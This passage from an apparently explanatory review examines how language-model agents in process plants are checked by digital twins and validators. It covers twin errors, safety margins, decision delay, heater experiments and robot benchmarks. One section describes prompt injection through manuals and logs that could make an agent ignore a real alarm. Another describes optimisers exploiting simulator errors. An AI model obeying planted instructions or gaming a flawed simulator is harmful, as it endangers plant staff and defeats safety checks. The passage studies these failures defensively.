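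The fouled reactor calls for the kind of judgement the researchers want from a language model. As deposits build up, the PID controller opens the cooling valve further until it is fully open, and the temperature keeps rising. Asking for a lower temperature has no effect because cooling is already at its maximum. The successful recoveries came from reducing the inflow instead, which lowered the heat from the reaction but also the amount of product.

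None of these runs involved equipment, so the study does not test whether the method transfers to a real plant. The simulation may also have favoured the validator. In the version of the reactor that the researchers released with their tutorial, the same program serves as both the plant and the twin, so the forecast can hardly be wrong. The agents also received the correct fault diagnosis from the monitoring component, whereas a real monitoring system might misidentify the fault. Fifty successful runs are also few by industrial standards. A system that failed in one run out of 20 on average would still have about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

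### The case for ordinary graph search

Choosing a route through the mixing unit's eight states is a small search problem. Computers have been able to find exact solutions to such problems since the 1950s, so readers may reasonably ask why a language model is needed.

In an earlier experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had a language model find paths from a faulty state to normal operation in randomly generated state machines, which are maps of states and the permitted transitions between them. The maps had 4 to 25 states and 4 to 300 transitions. The abstract reports 180 maps, but the results list 20 for each of ten sizes, or 200 in total. A program followed each path and reported any forbidden transition, and the model then had up to five more attempts. The program kept the last path even if it was invalid.

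GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path within the five reprompts. GPT-4o's first attempt was valid in 80–100% of cases, depending on the size of the map, and GPT-4o-mini's in 70–100%. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, did badly on large maps. With 20 or 25 states, its first attempt was valid 25% of the time, and five reprompts raised this only to 30%. Vyas and Mercangöz found that most reprompts led to a path the model had already tried, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid those paths.

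Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, would find a shortest path through any of these maps in a fraction of a second. GPT-4o-mini's paths were up to 1.1 steps longer than necessary on average. The experiment tests whether models can follow a map and respond to corrections, and its results give no reason to replace a search algorithm with a model.

Vyas and colleagues agree that a language model should not replace graph search. They argue that it helps in four situations:

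- The descriptions of symptoms and faults are in ordinary language, and nobody has turned them into a complete set of rules.
- Recovery means trading off several setpoints against one another, as in the fouled reactor.
- Operators need a readable explanation of the proposed action.
- Engineers want to cover new faults or sensors by adding to the stored plant knowledge, without redesigning the controller.

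The mixing experiment hardly fits this list. It had five known faults, and four required the bypass. A five-row table could have given the right route every time, and the stored plant knowledge already linked each state to its pumps and valves. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues accept that a language model is the wrong tool when existing rules cover the problem, the range of faults is narrow, or the plant needs a response within milliseconds.

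The reactor is a better case, but the experiment compared the two language models only with each other, not with a conventional optimiser, which could also search for three setpoints using the same simulation. The strongest argument for a language model is that it might handle a fault nobody anticipated, but this loop is poorly suited to testing that. The twin can simulate only faults that somebody has modelled, so if a new fault occurred, the validator would check the proposal against a simulation that doesn't include the fault.

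### Why the model does not make its own forecast

A digital twin takes a lot of work to build. Letting the language model predict the result of an action would save much of that work, and the model can write a plausible account of what the action will do.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared a language model's temperature forecasts for a small electric heater, part of a two-heater experiment, with a numerical solution of the physical equations. The forecast was 0.09 K too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 K too high after 30 seconds, the time each heater setting ran before the next decision. Between those two times, the numerical solution rose by 0.53 K, while the model's forecast rose by 3.74 K.

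The equation for the heater's temperature T shows what probably went wrong:

m·c·dT/dt = P − U·A·(T − Ta) − ε·σ·A·(T⁴ − Ta⁴)

The left side is the rate at which the heater stores heat, where m is its mass and c is its heat capacity. P is the electrical power. The other two terms are the heat lost to the surrounding air and by radiation, which depend on the air temperature Ta, the heater's surface area A and some constants.

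This heater needs 2 joules to warm by 1 K. The model forecasts a steady rise of about 0.14 K per second, which is what 0.28 W of power would produce if no heat escaped. But at about 305.6 K, in a room at 293 K, the heater loses roughly 0.15 W and 0.08 W through the two loss terms. That leaves only about 0.05 W to warm it, so its temperature should rise at about a sixth of the forecast rate. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's worked examples, a model left out the heat losses in the same way. In another, it calculated the whole interval in a single step, although the losses change with temperature.

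A newer model could write a short program to solve the equation properly, but it would then be using a simulator. If a model instead checks a proposed action with its own forecast, the same mistake can affect both. For example, a model that leaves out heat losses will choose too little power, and its forecast will wrongly show that this is enough.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested imagined outcomes more systematically, using a text-based household game in which an agent finds, heats, cleans and moves objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model rated four candidate actions, one of which was impossible in the current situation. They changed only the note that accompanied each action.

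When the note gave the true result of the action, the three models chose the best action 8 to 11 percentage points more often. When it gave the model's own prediction instead, accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, described 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked. The two larger models did so for about a quarter of them, but they rarely chose impossible actions anyway, so their better forecasts added little to the information they were already using. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 5 points when given forecasts from one of the larger models, which contained information it lacked.

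The results were different over whole games. Imagining outcomes raised the success rate of one larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as showing it the true results (88.8%). Yet when the agent went to a place because it had imagined the target object there, the object was missing about two-thirds of the time. Giving the agent a note that only repeated what it had last seen at each location produced a success rate of 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the imagined outcomes helped mainly by reminding the model of relevant facts, so that it did not have to search a long history for them.

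A household game has no temperatures or flow rates, so the percentages do not carry over to a process plant. The distinction still seems relevant, because asking an agent to think through an action's consequences may improve its proposals, but a validator has to supply evidence from outside the language model.

An accurate simulator does not help much if the agent decides when to use it and what the result means. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment where they could try actions first. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and sliding boxes around a grid, all in simulation. With the copy available, the average success rate fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 36%, while GPT-5's rose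 from 47% to 48%.

Some models rarely used the simulator, while others used it constantly and kept replanning without making progress. Requiring a simulation before every action made performance even worse. Because the simulator was accurate, Qian and colleagues attribute the problem to how the agents chose what to simulate and how they interpreted the results.

In the loop for process plants, fixed code simulates every proposal, and fixed rules either accept it or give a specific reason for rejecting it. The model therefore doesn't decide whether to simulate or how to judge the result. Qian and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but the failures they found are a good argument for it. Newer agents may use simulators better, but a plant operator would still have little reason to make the simulation optional.

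### A learned forecaster in place of a physics model

Many plants have years of sensor records but no simulation. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) tried to build a validator from a forecasting model instead. They used TimesFM, a Google model that predicts how a series of numbers will continue. It was trained on a large and varied collection of time series, and they did not train it further on data from their plant.

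Their data came from Secure Water Treatment, an experimental plant that researchers use to study cyberattacks. The program forecasts the water level in one tank 24 time steps ahead. If the forecast goes above 1,000 mm, a small Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proposes three ways to drain the tank. Each has a rate μ, in millimetres per time step, and a duration δ. A range check requires μ to be between −60 and 0 and δ to be between 5 and 50 steps. The program then adjusts the forecast level ŷ at each step t:

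ŷ′ = ŷ + μ·(t + 1) while t < δ, and ŷ′ = ŷ + μ·δ afterwards

For example, if the drain rate is −20 mm per step for ten steps, the adjusted forecast is 20 mm lower at the first step and 200 mm lower from the tenth onwards. The program picks the proposal whose adjusted forecast has the lowest peak.

In 15 trials, Gopali and colleagues added artificial spikes, drifts or noise to the recorded water level. The forecast crossed the limit in eight trials, and the chosen action brought the adjusted forecast back under it in five. The action succeeded in four trials when an LSTM did the forecasting and in two with a TCN, both older types of neural network that the researchers trained on the plant's data.

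These counts do not establish that TimesFM is the better validator, because the program judged each forecaster by its own forecasts, and their forecasts differed on how high the water would go. The LSTM forecast a breach in only four trials, and the chosen action removed all four. The TCN forecast breaches in six, and the chosen action removed two of them. No water level responded to any of the actions, so nobody can tell which forecasts were right.

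TimesFM predicts only what will happen if nobody intervenes, and the formula then subtracts the water drained from the tank. Because the range check admits only negative values of μ, every proposal that reaches the formula lowers the forecast at every step. The calculation can therefore rank these proposals by their forecast peaks, but it cannot show that one would make matters worse.

Gopali and colleagues report that Gemini sometimes proposed adding water to the overfull tank, and they credit the forecaster with blocking this, though the rule that μ must be negative would have blocked it on its own. They also report that the system carried out no invalid action, but the range check alone would explain this. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out changes in inflow, surges in the pipes and sensor delay, and they propose replacing it with a calibrated simulator of the plant.

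## When the digital twin is wrong

A validator can reject a dangerous action only if the danger appears in the simulation. Suppose that a reaction in a cooled tank releases 40 kW of heat, the cooling water is at 300 K, and the cooling jacket removes 1 kW for every degree by which the reactor is warmer than the water. The temperature settles where the heat removed equals the heat released:

Q = UA·(T − Tc)

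Here Q is the heat released, T is the reactor temperature, Tc is the cooling water temperature, and UA measures how easily heat passes through the jacket wall. The twin calculates that the reactor will settle at 340 K, below the 350 K limit, so the validator approves the action. But if deposits have reduced UA by a quarter since engineers last measured it, the reactor must be 53 degrees warmer than the water to lose 40 kW, and it settles at 353 K. A real reactor could get hotter still, because most reactions speed up as they warm, releasing heat faster.

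Other errors can lead to the same wrong approval:

| What is wrong | What the twin predicts | What the reactor does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter: the twin uses 40 kW of reaction heat, but the true figure is 52 kW | Settles at 340 K | Settles at 352 K |
| Wear since calibration: deposits have reduced UA by a quarter | Settles at 340 K | Settles at 353 K |
| Stale starting state: the temperature reading is ten minutes old, and the reactor has warmed by 7 K since | Peaks at 345 K | Peaks at about 352 K |
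| Missing physics: the twin leaves out a side reaction that starts at 338 K | Settles at 340 K | Keeps warming as the side reaction adds heat |
| Unmodelled fault: a feed valve leaks when closed | Cools once the feed stops | Stays hot because reactant keeps flowing in |

A careful test run can expose a parameter that was wrong from the start, but wear is harder to notice because the twin used to be right. NIST's *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), also known as IR 8356, points out that equipment decays even when idle, while its twin stays the same unless sensor data updates it. For example, a metal part can develop hairline fractures that the twin does not include. NIST also recommends accurate timestamps for both the object and the twin, which would let software detect the ten-minute-old reading.

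Recalibrating a digital twin can leave it wrong if its model omits a physical process. Suppose the twin omits a side reaction that releases heat only at higher temperatures. An engineer could make the twin match the measured temperature by increasing the modeled heat of the main reaction, but the twin would then be wrong at lower temperatures, where the side reaction does not occur.

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their twin can check actions only against faults modelled beforehand. A monitoring program built to recognize three faults may misclassify a fourth as the most similar of the three before the simulation even runs. The twin then simulates the wrong fault, and the validator approves an action suited to that fault.

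### When the agent and the validator share a mistake

Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in one case in 20, and the validator approves one harmful action in 20. If these mistakes are unrelated, a harmful action gets through in one case in 400. If a thermometer that reads 8 K too low causes both mistakes, they happen together, and a harmful action gets through in as many as one case in 20. The validator's approval is then almost no evidence that the action is safe.

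In the equations for the validation loop described earlier, the prompt and the validator both use the plant's state x and the stored plant knowledge K. If the stored knowledge gives the reactor's limit as 360 K when it should be 350 K, the model will target a temperature below 360 K and the validator will check it against the same wrong limit, so it could approve a temperature above 350 K.

For critical objects, NIST suggests building more than one twin independently. The idea comes from n-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run in parallel, and a voting program chooses the final output. This helps with errors in the code or equations but not with a faulty thermometer, since three twins that start from the same false reading can all reach the same wrong answer. The twins also need separate sensors and, ideally, separate sources for their parameters.

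### Twins that language models build

*Digital Twin Builder* (Dziuba, Egorova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that turns a written description of a manufacturing process into a digital twin. Separate agents talk to the user, design the data structure and write the code. On a benchmark of steel casting and cement plants, the system scored 100% on structural tests, 5.5 times the score of a single language model.

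Tests of this kind can show that a twin has the right parts and that they fit together, but they would not reveal a value of UA that is a third too high. Finding that error requires comparing the twin's predictions with measurements from the plant, and the structural score doesn't predict how closely they will match.

A simulation can also run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 written requests for simulations in MOOSE, a widely used physics program, and compared the equations in each answer with an expert's version. For three models, 41% to 60% of the simulations that ran differed from the expert's version, often because of a wrong coefficient or boundary condition. The rate was 68% for the newer GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

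These departures usually changed the results. In a subset that the researchers solved numerically, 56 of 63 faulty simulations were off by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 that passed every check. The OpenAI models ran with their reasoning switched off, and each model had one attempt per request, so an agent that could revise its work might do better. Results also depend on the task. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave models notes on the simulation software they were to use. On machines made of rigid parts, the best open-weight model succeeded 86.0% of the time and the best proprietary one 91.4%.

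Song, Liu and colleagues also measured a shared error directly. They had each model write a specification of what it understood the request to mean. A program then compared the simulation with that specification and reported any differences, and the model revised its code. For three of the seven models, this worked less well than telling the model to check its own work. In 28 of the 35 simulations that got worse with GPT-5.4 mini, the model had misread the request, the program reported that the code differed from this misreading, and the model changed the code to match it. Once the researchers corrected the specifications, the program's reports helped all three models more than self-checking did. The checking program worked as intended throughout, but it needed a specification from outside the model.

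Language models can also produce convincing arguments for a wrong result. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher new to the field used GPT and Claude models to simulate a furnace that grows graphene. One version of the code mishandled large changes in gas density, and the simulated methane level fell to about 27% of its inlet value. It looked as if the growing graphene had consumed the rest. In another case, the assistant gave plausible physical arguments for wrong results through three revisions. A gas velocity of 14.6 m/s, which should have been 3.45 m/s, went unnoticed for 13 more prompts.

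Chiang and He recommend setting a numerical test for each stage before building it. For example, with the graphene reaction switched off, the methane level should be nearly the same everywhere, so any large drop must come from a mistake in the code. They never accepted the assistant's explanation as evidence that a stage was correct. The same practice would suit a digital twin, with some tests comparing its output to measurements from the plant.

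Some developers use a language model as the simulator instead of writing code for one. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software tools such as a fund-management system, giving seven models each tool's current state and code. Without extended reasoning, the models predicted the new state correctly at least 99% of the time when nothing changed, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something did. When three or more values changed and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still produced exactly the right reply message in 50% to 64% of cases, so an agent that read only the message would have no sign of the error.

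### Actions that work only in the simulation

An optimiser, a program that searches for the best action, can make a small error in the twin much more dangerous. Suppose it tests 1,000 feed schedules on the twin to find the one that makes the most product without exceeding 350 K. The twin is accurate for most schedules but underestimates the heat for a few. Those few appear to allow more production within the limit than they really do, so the optimiser is likely to choose one.

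Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this simulator exploitation. It can arise from a search for high scores in a model with errors, even without any intent to cheat.

A language model that keeps revising a rejected proposal is a weak optimiser of the same kind. With five reprompts, the validator may test six proposals. If all six are harmful and the twin has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The twin usually makes the same error on similar proposals, which would lower this figure. Still, a proposal that passes on the sixth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

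Making the twin more accurate on average may not solve the problem. According to *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025), when a system behaves partly at random, a simulator that predicts more accurately does not necessarily yield a strategy that performs better in reality. A twin could predict accurately in normal operation but poorly near the temperature limit, where the most productive schedules are.

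Dann and colleagues train the simulator against an opponent that searches for strategies where the simulator's errors matter most. In their experiments on standard control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The equivalent for a process plant would be to concentrate its few test runs near the limits that the agent is likely to approach.

### False data and hidden instructions

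A twin with the right equations can still be wrong if its data is false. NIST notes that twins often depend on large numbers of cheap, networked sensors, which may be unreliable or insecure. A twin also gathers the readings and the controls in one place, so an intruder who takes it over could operate the equipment while showing the staff normal readings. An agent that reads the plant's state from the twin would receive the same false readings.

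Addington (2026), in *From IT Security to Reality Risk*, proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of every sensor reading and linking each fingerprint to the one before. If somebody later changes a reading, the fingerprints no longer match. But a reading that was already false when the system recorded it, because of an attack or a broken sensor, would still receive a valid fingerprint.

Finding a false reading requires a second source of information, such as a thermometer of a different type on a separate connection. The cooling water can provide another check, because its flow rate and temperature rise show how much heat is leaving the reactor. If the water is carrying away far more heat than the reactor's thermometer reading implies, either one of the readings is wrong or the cooling jacket has changed. The monitoring program of Vyas and colleagues tracks these mismatches, which engineers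 call balance residuals.

Text can also mislead an agent. Agents that handle faults may read manuals, maintenance logs and alarm messages, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions in its prompt. If a log contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection when somebody plants the sentence deliberately, but an innocent note can have the same effect. A technician's old reminder to ignore a temperature alarm during a repair could cause an agent to ignore a real alarm months later.

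A validator that compares numbers with fixed limits does not process the manual's text, so an instruction hidden there cannot change its result. This protection is lost if a language model also extracted the limits from that manual. Engineers should therefore set the limits themselves and store them where the agent cannot edit them.

The Stuttgart production line is partly protected against hidden instructions because its data observer sends the agent only sentences that engineers wrote in advance. This leaves little room for anyone to insert new text through a sensor event. Manuals and handwritten logs cannot be restricted in this way. Software can label them as reference material, which makes the model less likely to obey instructions in them but does not guarantee that it will ignore them. Vyas and colleagues say their system would need protection against prompt injection, access control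 and audit logs, among other things, before industrial use.

### Comparing forecasts with measurements

Software that compares the twin's forecast with measurements while an action runs can stop the action as well as raise an alarm. Addington defines drift as the distance between the predicted and measured states, and proposes a safety stop when drift exceeds a threshold. For example, if the twin forecasts 340 K and the reactor passes 344 K while still warming, the software can stop the action before the reactor reaches its temperature limit.

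The threshold is hard to choose because a low one lets ordinary noise keep stopping the plant, while a high one delays the detection of real changes. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) compares several methods for a 3D-printing process over 30 repeated runs, measuring false alarms, missed changes and detection delay. One method had little freedom to adjust the twin's model and raised frequent false alarms under noisy conditions, probably because it left errors in the model that the detector flagged as new drift.

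Engineers can recalibrate the twin once drift appears, or software can recalibrate it continuously. *Darpan* (2026) describes a test on computing infrastructure in which the researchers reduced processing capacity and network speed without entering the changes into the twin. A twin that kept its original settings mispredicted response times by 79.1% on average, while one that updated continuously was off by 20.3%. A much simpler method that used only the eight most recent runs was off by 23.9%, so most of the improvement came simply from using recent data.

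In a similar test on a radio network, *OpenTwin* (2026) reports an average error of 5.89% when software blended two recalibration methods, compared with 8.72% and 10.59% when each was used alone. The blend's advantage came from the runs with drift. *Developing a Calibrated Physics-Based Digital Twin for Construction Vehicles* (2025) reports that a twin of a wheel loader followed the real machine much better after calibration, judged by pressure and force measurements. These percentages do not carry over to a chemical reactor, but the results support routinely recalibrating twins against real equipment.

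Recalibrating the twin can hide a sensor fault. If the reactor's thermometer starts to read 8 K too low, the software can make the twin agree with it by assuming that the cooling works better than it does. This removes the mismatch, which was the only warning of the fault. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a safer arrangement in which the updated model first runs beside the live one and replaces it only after validation. That validation should include a sensor that the software did not use for the update.

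### A margin for error: the 350 K example

Even a well-calibrated twin makes errors, so the validator should not treat its forecast as exact. Suppose the limit is 350 K and the twin predicts that an action will produce a peak of 346 K. In earlier runs, the real peak was sometimes higher than predicted, and in 95% of cases the difference was below 6 K. The validator adds this margin to the forecast:

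346 K + 6 K = 352 K

This is above 350 K, so the validator rejects the action. An action passes only if its predicted peak is 344 K or lower. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the same logic to moving robots by measuring the gap between predicted and true paths and tightening the limits by that amount.

The rejected action might well have been safe. The reactor would have exceeded 350 K only if the twin's error had been more than 4 K, and most past errors may have been smaller. The validator rejected the action because the evidence did not support 95% confidence that the peak temperature would stay within the limit.

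A statistical method called conformal prediction gives an exact rule for choosing the margin. Engineers sort k past errors from smallest to largest and, for a permitted failure rate δ, take the error in position r:

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 past errors and δ = 0.05, r is 96, so the margin is the 96th smallest error. The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ past errors (*Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters*, 2026), which is 19 for 95% confidence and 99 for 99%. With only 19 errors at 95% confidence, the margin is the largest of them.

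The safety margin needs to account only for errors in the dangerous direction. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) scores an error as zero when the model was too cautious, so a reactor run that stayed cooler than predicted would not increase the margin.

The margin reduces production. Suppose that the rejected action would have made 1,000 kg of product an hour, and that every 1% cut in the feed lowers the output by 1% and the peak by 0.4 K. Lowering the predicted peak from 346 K to 344 K takes a 5% cut, so the plant makes 950 kg an hour and loses 1,200 kg a day. With a perfect twin, the plant could run up to 350 K and make 1,100 kg an hour, so the 6 K margin reduces output by 150 kg an hour. If better calibration halved the margin to 3 K, the plant would recover half of that. Managers can use this figure to decide how much a better twin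 is worth.

Addington found a similar trade-off in a toy simulation of a supply chain, where the controls depended on an action's possible impact. As the thresholds became stricter, the share of proposals that were valid but blocked rose from 1.8% to 9.7%.

Even with a 95% margin, as many as one in 20 approved actions could exceed the limit if each had a predicted peak of exactly 344 K. The plant therefore still needs hard limits that work independently of the agent.

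The 95% figure also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Wear breaks this assumption, and the agent can too. The past errors may have been measured on actions that human operators chose, while an agent may prefer actions close to the limit, where the twin is less accurate. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* warns that its own guarantee may fail because the controller in use can behave differently from the one that produced the data.

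One response is to re-estimate the margin as new forecast errors come in, as *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) does. This corrects the margin only after some forecasts have been wrong, so a new agent should start with a wider margin or with actions that operators have used before.

### Refusing to act outside the tested range

A margin based on the twin's past errors cannot cover an action unlike anything the plant has done. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) explains why recalibration does not help either. If a model fits each action separately, its estimate for an untried action stays at the simulator's original prediction, even when data from other actions improve the rest of the model.

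The validator should therefore refuse actions outside the range where engineers have compared the twin with the plant. It should check values in combination, not just separately. The plant may have run with a high feed rate on one day and warm cooling water on another, but never with both, and together they could make it overheat.

An ensemble, a group of models that predict the same quantity, can help find where the tested range ends. Models that differ in their equations or training data tend to agree where measurements are plentiful and diverge where they are scarce. If one predicts 341 K and another 349 K, the software should refuse the action or use the higher figure. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may share a mistake.

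When an action is refused, something still has to control the plant. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot that has to avoid spilling a bottle. Before each short sequence of movements, a learned model predicts the probability of a spill at every step. The robot carries out the sequence only if the highest predicted probability is below a threshold set from past data. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over. In a chemical plant, the fallback might cut the feed and fully open the cooling valve. Engineers should test that response on the plant itself, because a fallback tested only in the twin could fail for the same reason as the action it replaces.

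## Response time and control quality on real equipment

Simulating a proposal, checking it and sending it back to the model all take time, and a real plant keeps changing meanwhile. A shower at the end of a long pipe presents the same problem. Someone who finds the water cold turns the tap, feels no change and turns it further. The water then arrives far too hot, and the next correction will also take effect late. Making smaller turns can avoid these swings, but it then takes longer to reach a comfortable temperature.

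### How delay limits a control loop

Engineers describe many slow processes with three numbers. The gain K is how far the output eventually moves for each unit of change in the input. The dead time θ is how long the output takes to start moving after the input changes. The time constant τ is how long the output then takes to cover about 63% of its total change. Pipes and sensors cause some dead time, and an agent that needs 34 seconds to decide adds those 34 seconds to it.

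For a proportional controller, the strength of the feedback is Kp·K, the controller's gain times the process gain. To find the largest value that keeps the loop stable, we can consider a temperature that swings around its setpoint in a regular wave. The controller acts against each deviation, but if the effect lags by half a cycle, it arrives when the temperature is on the other side of the setpoint and makes the swing worse.

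The dead time contributes a lag of ωθ, where ω is the speed of the wave in radians per second, and the process contributes arctan(ωτ). Half a cycle is π radians, so the critical wave satisfies:

ωθ + arctan(ωτ) = π

A slow process also damps fast waves, and the swing keeps a constant size when the feedback exactly makes up for the damping:

Kp·K = √(1 + (ωτ)²)

With any larger value, the swings grow. For τ = 120 s, solving the first equation numerically and putting ω into the second gives:

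| Dead time θ | ω (radians per second) | Lag from dead time | Lag from process | Largest stable Kp·K | Error left at half that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.791 | 90.6° | 89.4° | 94.9 | 2% |
| 12.5 s | 0.131 | 93.6° | 86.4° | 15.7 | 11% |
| 34 s | 0.051 | 99.3° | 80.7° | 6.2 | 24% |

The two lags in each row add up to 180°, which confirms the solutions. The last column shows the error that a proportional controller leaves with a safety factor of two, which is 1/(1 + Kp·K) of the requested change. An integral term would remove this error but not the dead time.

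An agent is worse off than the table indicates because it also holds each setting until its next decision. If it reads the temperature, thinks for T seconds and then holds the new power for another T seconds while it thinks again, the limit becomes 1/(1 − e^(−T/τ)). For T = 34 s, that is 1/(1 − 0.753), or about 4. A disturbance that arrives just after a reading can go uncorrected for 68 seconds, 34 until the next reading and 34 while the agent decides.

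The limit depends on the ratio of the delay to the system's time constant. One decision an hour was enough for GPT-4 in Song and colleagues' simulated office because conditions there changed slowly.

### The two-heater experiment

Vyas and Mercangöz measured the effect of slow decisions on real hardware. They used two small heaters on separate Arduino circuit boards, far enough apart that neither warmed the other much. A fan blew on one heater throughout to imitate a fault. The task was to keep the heaters' average temperature at a setpoint.

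A language model proposed a power for each heater. The system checked whether the proposal would bring the average closer to the setpoint and whether both powers were between 0 and 0.3 W. If either check failed, the model tried again. After a fixed number of rounds, the software applied the best proposal. The heat capacity and heat losses used in the paper imply a time constant of about 110 seconds, so the calculation above is a reasonable guide to these heaters.

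The hardware trials were hard to repeat because the starting temperatures, room conditions and the model's response time all varied. The researchers therefore built a simulation of the equipment, which they call a digital twin, and compared most of the models in it. The simulation paused while the model reasoned, but the real heaters kept running.

| | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
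| Decisions timed | 53 | 148 |
| Mean decision time | 34.2 s | 12.5 s |
| Shortest and longest | 10.6 s and 72.7 s | 5.1 s and 93.0 s |
| Average error with PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Average error with GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Reprompts for temperature and power | 39 and 20 | 19 and 0 |

The errors are average distances from the setpoint, weighted by how long each lasted. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the longer decision times on hardware mainly to the heaters, which kept running under the old command while the model generated an answer. The temperatures kept changing, so the next readings conflicted with the model's predictions. This led to more reprompts, which delayed the decision further.

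The language model's error was 35% larger than that of PID control on the real heaters and almost three times as large on the simulated ones, although the abstract describes their performance as "similar". Its root mean square error, which gives more weight to large deviations, was 11% larger on hardware and three times as large in simulation.

"Similar" is therefore a defensible description of the hardware result, where the average errors differed by about 0.27 degrees, but not of the simulation result. The hardware comparison still makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because PID control did much worse on hardware than in simulation. The results table gives one figure per controller and no spread between runs, so repeating the experiment could change the hardware gap considerably.

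GPT-3.5 was also the best of the five language models in the simulation. GPT-4o had an average error of 0.82 and GPT-4o-mini 1.29. Two small Llama models had errors of 1.88 and 2.12, nine and ten times the PID controller's.

The simulated heaters waited for each decision, so delay could not have caused the errors in simulation. Some of the decisions were bad. In one example, the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and that heater overheated.

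*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports similar mistakes in another temperature-control task. At 28.2 °C, with a setpoint of 26.7 °C, GPT-4o's explanation described turning on the fan and reducing the heater to zero, but its plan kept the heater at 0.50. Qwen-3 14B treated a temperature of 25.9 °C as equal to a setpoint of 26.7 °C. Operators who want explanations from a controller would have to compare them with its commands.

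### Current models on robots

The language models in the heater tests are several generations old. Researchers have tested current models in robotics, where they now let general-purpose language models choose a robot's movements directly.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) timed GPT-6 Astra on 74 robot tasks. The model's median decision took 31.9 seconds, compared with 0.11 seconds for π0.5, a model trained specifically to control robots and about 290 times faster. Neither model had been trained on the particular tasks, but GPT-6 Astra completed more of them than π0.5 in all five task groups. GPT-6 Astra takes about as long per decision as GPT-3.5 did with the heaters, but it can do much harder work in that time.

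Such a slow controller can succeed because a block on a table usually stays where it is, so the agent can look again and retry if the gripper misses. Across 12 sets of tasks, half of the successful runs included at least one failed action, and the agent eventually recovered from 58% of its failures. On desk tasks with a real two-armed robot, it recovered from only 32%, and 7 of 100 runs succeeded. Slow responses would be a bigger problem with an overheating reactor, whose state gets worse while the agent chooses its next action.

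Walking robots also need fast responses. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's walk directly at 50 commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model was too slow. At the median decision time Du, Kuang and colleagues measured, the robot would need about 1,600 commands during a single decision. The model did better with a cheap robot arm when it chose positions for the gripper and ordinary software calculated the joint movements. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20.

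The models' decisions are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Speed and cost are still obstacles. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. These figures include failed attempts, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12. Playground projects that the success rate would reach about nine in ten if progress since September continued for a year. The time and cost per completed task would fall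 about tenfold even if the model became no faster.

Dedicated robot controllers still have an advantage in some kinds of movement. In a simulated contest described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models were worse than one specialised controller at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. All four were better than specialised controllers at following instructions and understanding space.

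The contest's organisers also removed parts of the system to see how much each mattered. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Better measurements can therefore save time even if the model makes each decision no faster.

### The humanoid test

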